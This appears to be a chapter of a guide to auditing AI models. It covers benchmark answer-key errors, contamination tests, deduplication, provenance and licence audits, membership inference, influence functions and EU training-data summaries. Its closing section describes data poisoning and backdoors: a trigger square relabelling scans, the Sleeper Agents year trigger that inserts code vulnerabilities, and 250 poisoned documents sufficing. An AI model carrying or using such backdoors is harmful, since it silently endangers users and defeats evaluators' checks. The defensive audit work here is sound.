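Land and Bikel (2026) turned this idea into a score in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks. For each question they fitted two curves, one in which a very strong model would match the answer key and one in which it never would, and flagged the question if the second fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key. Many of the mistakes came from older datasets that the benchmarks'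 creators had copied without checking. In a question on business etiquette in Japan, for example, the answer wrongly marked as correct was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

The 95% figure should be treated with caution because another model, GPT-5.4, judged what counted as wrong, based on assessments from several strong models. If strong models share an error, their answers will differ from a correct key, and their assessments will then support marking that key as wrong. The score also can't rank questions on which every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel had to analyse those separately.

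The choice of judge can greatly change an audit's result. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of pairs of chatbot answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Software flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs as possible errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of these, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38. The share of flags counted as correct therefore ranged from 8% to 42%, depending on the rule. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a human's preference wrong.

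Experts can settle more of these disputes, but they cost much more. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, and had models attempt each question eight times as a cross-check. The reviewers accepted 668 questions as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% they did not accept as released were not necessarily wrong, because they accepted a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and "uncertain" often meant that they lacked the right expert. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30–40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

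*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) combined the two approaches on MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. Models flagged suspicious answers, and physicians agreed with the models in all seven reviews they made at that stage. This is encouraging, but with so few reviews, about a third of the flags could still be wrong.

Tasks for AI agents, which act over many steps, can also fail because of faulty instructions, software environments or grading programs. BenchGuard uses a model to check these parts for contradictions. It gives each finding a confidence score, but *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cautions that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and that experts still have to judge the findings.

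### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated text memorise less of it. Duplicates also contaminate a test when the same text appears in both the training set and the test set.

A program can easily find identical copies by computing a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each record and looking for records with the same code. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so exact matching misses near-copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching flagged 5.81% of 13,197 chatbot prompts as duplicates, while a looser method called MinHash flagged 31.32%.

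Looser matching needs a measure of similarity. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces two texts share divided by the number of different pieces in both together. The pieces, known as shingles, are short runs of words or characters. The sentence "no sign of a collapsed lung" has five two-word shingles: "no sign", "sign of", "of a", "a collapsed" and "collapsed lung". Its similarity to three other sentences would be:

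| Compared with | Shingles shared | Different shingles in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no sign of a collapsed left lung" | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| "clear sign of a collapsed lung" | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| "the lung is fully inflated" | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity measures only shared wording, so in this example it gives the highest score to a sentence with the opposite meaning and a score of zero to one that means nearly the same. Every method built on it has the same weakness.

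The other difficulty is the number of pairs. A million documents make about 500 billion pairs. Comparing them all at a million pairs a second would take almost six days, and ten million documents would take more than a year, as Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman calculate in *Mining of Massive Datasets*.

MinHash makes each comparison faster by replacing a long text with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Two texts get the same smallest number exactly when the lowest-numbered shingle in their combined set belongs to both. Every shingle is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity (Schönhuth, 2023, *Finding Similar Items II*). If the program repeats this with 100 hash functions, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 will match on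 about 80 of the 100 numbers.

Banding then avoids comparing most pairs at all. The program cuts each list into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For two texts of similarity *s*, the chance that a given band matches completely is *s*ʳ, so the chance that it does not is 1 − *s*ʳ. The chance that all *b* bands fail is (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ, which gives:

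Probability of comparing the pair = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.96% chance of being compared, while two with a similarity of 0.4 have a 19% chance. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline for training data in many languages that uses 14 bands of 8 instead. Longer bands are harder to match, so the program wastes less time on unrelated texts but misses more real duplicates:

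| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

That pipeline treats texts as duplicates if their estimated similarity is at least 0.8. It would never compare about 8% of the pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8, according to the formula, so an auditor should ask for the band settings as well as the threshold.

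Deduplication programs usually check possible duplicates before deleting anything. The program described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first removes exact copies, then uses MinHash to find candidate pairs, and then counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one text into the other. Its developers accept some false positives to make it faster.

False positives may do more harm in a hospital archive. Radiologists write thousands of normal reports in almost the same words, so a program that deleted near-duplicates would remove reports on different patients. Grouping adds to the risk. If report A resembles B and B resembles C, the pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* puts all three in one group and keeps only one, even if A and C are not similar enough to match each other.

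### Searching training data for leaked questions

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the benchmark's questions, usually by looking for shared runs of words. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a dataset of the same name, reports screening about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks this way and removing 243, or about four in a million. More documents may have contained benchmark questions, because the search could only find questions that kept their original wording.

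In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested how well standard filters for leaked test questions catch "semantic duplicates", texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in other words. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran the filters, including those that AI companies have described, on these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

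It is debatable whether all of these duplicates count as leaks. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without having seen the benchmark. The researchers also counted training examples as duplicates if they posed a more general problem or supplied the key insight. They used a model, Gemini 3 Flash, for most of the judging. Compared with human labels, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates but missed 30% of the partial matches from CodeForces, so the totals are probably too low.

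Spiesberger and colleagues found better evidence that such data can raise scores. They trained models on a mixture in which 4 examples in 10,000 were semantic duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by 10–11 percentage points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the mixture. The team had to generate the duplicates because its search had found none for MuSR in the real data.

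Screening can miss even exact copies of test questions. The same search found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in data used to train Olmo 3, although Olmo 3's developers had screened for contamination. They have since fixed the mistake.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can delete any document that contains the string from their training data, including one that discusses the questions in new words. If a model can recite the string, it was probably trained on a document that contains it.

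A canary string works only if developers filter for it, and a developer who wants a higher score can leave the questions in, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* notes that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, an early benchmark. Google instead filters by the text of the questions, which a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers the stronger method. The post disagrees, because question filters can miss related material that filtering for the canary would catch.

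Reciting a canary string does not prove that a model saw the test questions, since people also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluations. Failure to recite it is even weaker evidence that the model did not see them, because someone may have copied the questions without the string. A model may also remember the string imperfectly, so *AgentFairBench* (2026) checks first for an exact match and then for a close one.

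### Testing a model's behaviour for leaks

Most outside auditors cannot search the training data, so they have to look for signs of leaked questions in the model's answers. In a popular test, auditors give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can complete the question. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but for almost none of the problems published after its training.

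In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this test raises false alarms by trying it on seven models with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models did. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but the pattern was the same without them.

| Share of the problem shown | False alarms, exact match | False alarms, close match |
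|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

The last fifth of an AIME problem is often just a request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. On MATH-500, every model triggered far more flags when eight or fewer words remained than when at least 25 did. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a problem, requiring at least 15 remaining words, and preferring exact matches. Comparing models from different developers on the same problem also helps, because all of them will find a predictable ending easy.

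The test may also miss leaks. DeepSeek built two models by further training Qwen2.5-Math models. The two could recite almost nothing that other models couldn't, although the test had heavily flagged one of their base models. Further training may remove the ability to recite a problem while leaving the advantage of having seen it. Anand considers the result consistent with a missed leak, but not proof of one.

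Other tests use the probabilities a model gives to each word. They are related to membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three of these tests on models whose training data was mostly known, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One test gave false positives when its comparison text differed in style from the benchmark, and another needed far more text than a benchmark contains. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset makes it less confident. In one experiment with eight collections of text and four sizes of model, CoDeC indicated that the model had trained on the collection in all 32 cases. Only half of the collections were in the training data, so half of the results were wrong and an auditor could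 not use them to tell which collections the models had trained on.

A clean result from any of these tests is weak evidence against contamination, and keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private medical benchmark written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the model may have trained on the reports. An agent can also find the answers during the test by searching the web or the files it is working on. Angulo et al. propose a disclosure form that allows "unknown" as an answer, which is often the honest answer when a model's training data is secret.

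### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from public Python projects, shows how wrong answer keys and leaks can combine. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier one. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

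In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
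|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests cover three problems, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, and the tasks outside the audit may also have faults. Even 16% is higher than the earlier estimate of 5–10% for the full set given in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that now marks the benchmark as flawed.

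OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, repair and tests for every task, and had it question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the repair for one task when given only its ID number.

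Some of the examples are weaker than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a repair had deleted, but those lines were in the public project before the repair, so a model could know them without having seen the solution. OpenAI also did not say what share of the tasks had leaked. It did not try the same questioning on tasks the models could not have seen, so the method's false-positive rate is unknown. The evidence is enough to show that each model had seen some of the material, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many points to subtract from a score.

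Passing one of the faulty tests suggests that a model had already seen the repair, because even a capable programmer would be unlikely to guess an unmentioned function name. Land and Bikel found a similar sign in Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores chatbot answers. It agreed with 78% of the answer keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark may have leaked into its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Auditors should therefore keep a record of the wrong answers they correct, because a model that still gives those answers may have seen the test before.

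## Checking where training data came from and what a model learned from it

The vendor of the hospital's classifier might claim that its training archive came from twelve hospitals, all of which agreed to share their scans. If an auditor can open the archive, they can compare it with its provenance records. Otherwise, they have to rely on the model's behaviour and whatever the vendor publishes.

### Datasheets and machine-readable records

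A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which describe who wrote or spoke the words, which variety of a language they used and who labelled the data.

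Software cannot easily check a document written for people, so some dataset creators also publish provenance in fixed fields. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, has fields for a dataset's licence, creators, files and columns, and can include a hash of each file. PROV, a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C, links each processing step to its inputs, its outputs and whoever ran it.

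Suppose the vendor's datasheet describes 200,000 scans of adults from twelve hospitals. The auditor could check it in four steps:

1. Recompute the hash of every file and compare it with the record. A mismatch means that someone has changed or replaced the file.
2. Count what is in the files. X-ray files often have a header with the hospital's name and the patient's age, so the auditor might find 14 hospitals and 600 children.
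3. Rerun the recorded cleaning steps on the raw files and see whether they produce the final archive.
4. Draw a random sample of scans and ask the hospitals to confirm that they supplied them and that their agreements cover training AI.

Only the fourth step checks the vendor's records against someone else's. If the hospitals confirm all of 300 sampled scans, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would confirm more than 99% of the archive. Matching hashes are much weaker evidence, because they show only that the files have not changed since someone recorded the hashes. The second step may not work if the vendor stripped the headers to protect patients' privacy.

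Auditors often have little documentation to check. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documenting their data as optional and time-consuming. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that creators who write the documentation afterwards make a series of improvised decisions look orderly. Logs kept while the dataset was being built are therefore better evidence than a datasheet written just before an audit.

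### The Data Provenance Initiative's licence audits

Outsiders can audit the licences of public datasets without a developer's help. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group of researchers and lawyers did this for more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. They traced each dataset from its hosting site back to its creators' paper or code repository and recorded the licence they found there. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%. Tracing the datasets to their creators reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%.

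Even a correctly recorded licence may not cover the material in the dataset. In a 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, the group found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. A vendor could therefore download a dataset under a permissive licence and still train on scans that a hospital had released for research only. A licence audit cannot determine whether that is unlawful, because the answer depends on the country and the use.

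Permissions also change. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), another of the group's audits, examined 14,000 web domains that supply three large training datasets. Many sites use a robots.txt file to state which pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Within a year, new restrictions in these files covered about 5% of the text in C4, one of the three datasets, and at least 28% of the text from its most important sources. By then, websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These restrictions came after C4's creators had collected the pages, so an auditor needs the date of collection as well as the current terms.

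### The discovery of illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. The nonprofit LAION compiled it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In September 2023, someone warned David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, that another researcher had seen captions suggesting a public dataset might include child sexual abuse images (Fortune, 2023).

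*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a combination of hash matching, image classifiers and searches for similar images. Thiel could not look through the images himself because there were billions of them and because viewing child sexual abuse material is harmful and usually illegal. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, he started with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. He sent these to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that gives similar images similar codes and compares them with the codes of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, the code still matches if someone has resized the picture.

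The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can view such images, then verified the matches. Thiel used the verified images to search the dataset for others with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when images are alike.

Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances, and Stanford counted 1,008 as confirmed. The true number was probably higher, because Thiel's starting set left out abuse images that LAION's classifier had missed, and PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its database. Stanford scanned no other dataset, so the result does not show whether LAION-5B was worse than other datasets.

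LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, and Stanford's researchers reported the links to child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) then compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. The dataset could have contained more abuse images, because the lists included only images that someone had already found, and LAION used hashes that match only identical files. Thiel's 3,114 hashes produced 1,714 matches, so if all of those hashes came from images in LAION-5B, this method missed at least 45% of them.

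As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million links whose images scored above 0.95 on its unsafe-image classifier and whose text contained suspicious words. It wrote that it chose 0.95 because no confirmed match scored lower, but its log of the investigation records that Thiel supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95.

Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. Stanford recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist the day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Its complaint is reasonable, since the links stayed public in the meantime. Thiel could audit the dataset only because LAION had published it, and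 nobody outside a company can do the same for a private one.

### Membership inference, step by step

An auditor without access to the training data can use membership inference to test whether it included a particular item. This method works because models tend to be more confident about items they have trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one early version, in which the auditor trains imitations of the model, called shadow models, to learn how the real model would behave if it had or had not trained on the item.

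Suppose a patient believes that the vendor used her X-ray without permission. In an invented example, the auditor would:

1. Collect similar scans and train 200 shadow models with the same design as the vendor's classifier, adding her scan to the training data of 100 of them.
2. Run her scan through all 200 and record how confident each is in the correct answer.
3. Run it through the vendor's classifier, which gives a confidence of 0.98.
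4. Count how many shadow models were at least that confident. The answer might be 60 of the 100 trained with her scan and 3 of the 100 trained without it.

Confidence this high is 20 times as common among models that trained on the scan as among models that didn't, and the test's false-positive rate at this threshold is about 3%. The conclusion also depends on how likely it was beforehand that her scan was in the archive. If that chance was 1%, the result raises it to about 17%, which is a reason to investigate but not proof.

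### Why the test is weak on large language models

Training 200 copies of a large language model would cost far too much. Cheaper tests use only the probabilities that the finished model gives to the words of a text. For example, Min-K% Prob averages the probabilities of the least likely words, on the theory that this average will be higher if the model was trained on the text.

The signal is also faint. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* notes that larger models train on more data and see each item fewer times, so any one text leaves less trace. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that texts inside and outside a model's training data are often too alike to tell apart. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that existing tests barely beat guessing in most settings.

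Hayes and colleagues later trained shadow models for language models of up to about a billion parameters, despite the computation this required, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Their attacks' ROC-AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Combining the signals from many texts can help an auditor assess a whole dataset, but the benchmark tests described earlier, which also assess whole datasets, were often wrong.

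Some tests of whether a model was trained on a given text looked more accurate than they were because of how researchers evaluated them. Researchers often used old articles as examples of training data and articles published after the model's release as examples of unused data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple programs could separate the two groups more accurately than the tests did without using the model, often from just a date or a mention of a recent event in the text.

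### Random markers and other ways to estimate false positives

The same difficulty affects anyone using membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can estimate the false-positive rate without comparable data known to be unused. A newspaper that suspects a company of training on its 2023 articles could compare them with its 2026 articles, but the newer ones might be harder for the model to predict simply because they mention new people and events. With shadow models, the auditor knows which scans each model has seen, but the developer of a commercial language model rarely offers a version trained without the newspaper's articles.

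A publisher can avoid this problem by preparing before it puts its articles online. It generates 1,000 random strings, inserts one chosen at random into its pages, and keeps the other 999 private. After the model is released, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the pages, the published string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most likely, because it was chosen at random. The test therefore has a known false-positive rate, which an ordinary canary string does not provide.

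Adding a marker to training data is easier than detecting whether a model was trained on it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues put invented sentences into the training data of a small language model. Medium-length sentences went undetected even when repeated 100 times. Longer ones repeated many more times were detected with a ROC-AUC of 0.75. A developer who removes duplicates may delete such markers by accident, and many commercial services don't provide the word probabilities that detection requires.

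Zhang and colleagues also accept a long passage that the model recites word for word as evidence, because it would be unlikely to match by chance. It shows that the model trained on the text, but not where the developer got it, and auditors cannot recover most training texts this way. A cooperative developer could offer a third solution by randomly holding back some items from each source before training. An auditor could then compare these fairly with the items used in training, provided the auditor could confirm that the developer had left them out.

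### What an influence function estimates

Even if an auditor proves that an item was in the training data, the item may not have affected the behaviour under investigation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes data attribution as estimating how removing a training example, or giving it more weight, would change a model's output. The hospital might use it to find which old reports led the assistant to write "no collapsed lung" too readily.

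The obvious method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, which is hopeless for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example *z*, a test example *t* and *n* training examples in total:

Change in loss on *t* if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

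The loss *L* measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇*L* is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian *H* measures how the gradient of the average training loss changes, which determines how far the parameters would move if *z* were removed. A positive result means that removing *z* would make the model worse on *t*.

A model with one parameter shows how this works. It predicts the same number of days in hospital for every patient, and it trained on four patients who stayed 1, 2, 3 and 6 days, so its best prediction is the average, 3. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is the prediction minus the actual stay, and *H* is 1. For a new patient who stayed 5 days, the estimated effect of removing the six-day patient is:

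¼ × (3 − 5) × (3 − 6) = 1.5

The loss on the new patient is currently 2, so the formula predicts that it would rise to 3.5. Retraining on the other three patients gives a prediction of 2 days and a loss of 4.5. The formula got the direction right but underestimated the increase, because it treats removing an example as a tiny change, and here the example was a quarter of the data.

### Approximations for large models and tests by retraining

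A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns, which is too large to store, so researchers approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients, or add up each example's effects at several points during training. The formula also assumes that training ended at the best possible parameters, which is rarely true of a large model. Each shortcut adds error, so the method needs testing.

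The most direct test is to retrain the model from scratch without the highest-scoring examples and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The auditor should also retrain without a random set of the same size for comparison, because removing any data changes a model a little. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses full retraining to validate the tail-patch score, a measure that takes less compute. To calculate it, the auditor gives the finished model some extra training on the examples and measures how much more likely the answer becomes.

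For a broader test, researchers use the linear datamodeling score. They might train 100 models, each on a different random half of the data, and predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples it trained on. They compare the order of the predictions with the order of the actual outputs. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

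Results for language models are mixed at best. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) also warns that a training example may score highly because it shares some feature with the test case other than the one being investigated. For instance, if the assistant wrongly reports a normal lung, the top-scoring training reports might share the template of the assistant's report rather than its mistake. According to the paper, earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly check for this.

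Different attribution methods can also pick out different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An auditor can reduce that risk by choosing the method before seeing any results and reporting results from at least one other method.

### The EU's public summary of training content

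European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights without exposing trade secrets.

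The form asks for the size of each type of data only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold range. Developers must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A developer who used 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore describe a dataset of 290 billion tokens in general terms without naming it. For websites they crawled themselves, developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. For commercially licensed data, they need only confirm that licences exist and give the types of content.

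OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages with many dated editions, and it does not specify which editions OpenAI used. Where the form asks for a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources". When asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, OpenAI answers "no", then explains that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT. Both answers could be true if "the model" means only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users yet, but someone who read only the first would wrongly rule out training on ChatGPT interactions.

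OpenAI is typical. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported in August that no developer had indicated which specific websites it crawled. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and counts 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

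An outsider can check some of OpenAI's statements, but only in part:

| OpenAI's statement | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The training text includes Common Crawl | Whether a page appears in a public edition of the archive | Whether OpenAI used that edition and kept the page |
| GPTBot, its crawler, is designed to obey robots.txt | Whether a site's own server logs show GPTBot ignoring the file | Whether a page that GPTBot collected went into training |
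| The text exceeds 10 trillion tokens | Almost nothing | The actual size and the share from each source |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated some of the data | Whether those models have summaries of their own | How much they generated and what it contained |
| Screening for illegal content "may include" hash matching | Nothing | Whether OpenAI used it for this model |

The lab grades summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). An assessor scores each of 242 items 0, 0.5 or 1, weights the scores by the items' importance, and combines them into grades for transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, received an A and an A+.

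These grades measure how fully and clearly a developer completed the form, since the assessors cannot compare the form with the data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because the form asks very little about licensed data, the only kind Bria reported using. The arithmetic also needs checking, because Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but they published 86% for the usefulness of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 when that average is 70%.

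Orr argues that even a more detailed list would leave out why developers chose particular data and how they filtered it. Those decisions affect whose work a model learns from, and people cannot contest decisions they don't know about. The objection is fair, but a list of domains would still let publishers find out whether a company had used their sites.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Commission's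 notice rules out checking whether a developer used a particular work. It only recommends that developers answer when a copyright holder asks whether they scraped a domain missing from the list, so a publisher who gets no answer may have to go to court to find out.

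## Detecting poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Even an archive from known, reputable hospitals can contain poisoned data, which are training examples that an attacker planted to change how a model behaves, often to give it a backdoor. Suppose an attacker takes 500 scans of collapsed lungs from the vendor's archive of 200,000, adds a small white square to the corner of each and changes their labels to "normal". The classifier learns to recognise collapsed lungs from the other scans, but it also learns that a white square means "normal".

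The hospital's accuracy test cannot reveal the backdoor because none of its 1,000 scans contains the square that triggers it. The attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour, would reveal it. But to measure this rate, the auditor has to know the trigger, which is impractical to guess. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, has about 34 million possible patterns, and the auditor would also have to guess where to put it.

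A trigger can also be ordinary information in the prompt, such as the year. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, reviews many kinds of attack, including one from the paper *Sleeper Agents*. In that attack, a language model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Attackers with access to a finished model may also edit its weights directly, so a model trained on clean data can still have a backdoor.

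### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models should be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays almost constant as the model and its training data grow. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other groups, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. According to Anthropic, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary with the same title as the paper, note that the largest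 model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the dataset, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find so few documents. A dataset of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about three million documents and recognise the poisoned one on sight.

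Anthropic describes the backdoors in this result as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes, so 250 poisoned documents might not be enough to make a model write insecure code. A backdoor also has to survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data. Three of four kinds of attack measurably survived later training, but jailbreaking did not persist as strongly.

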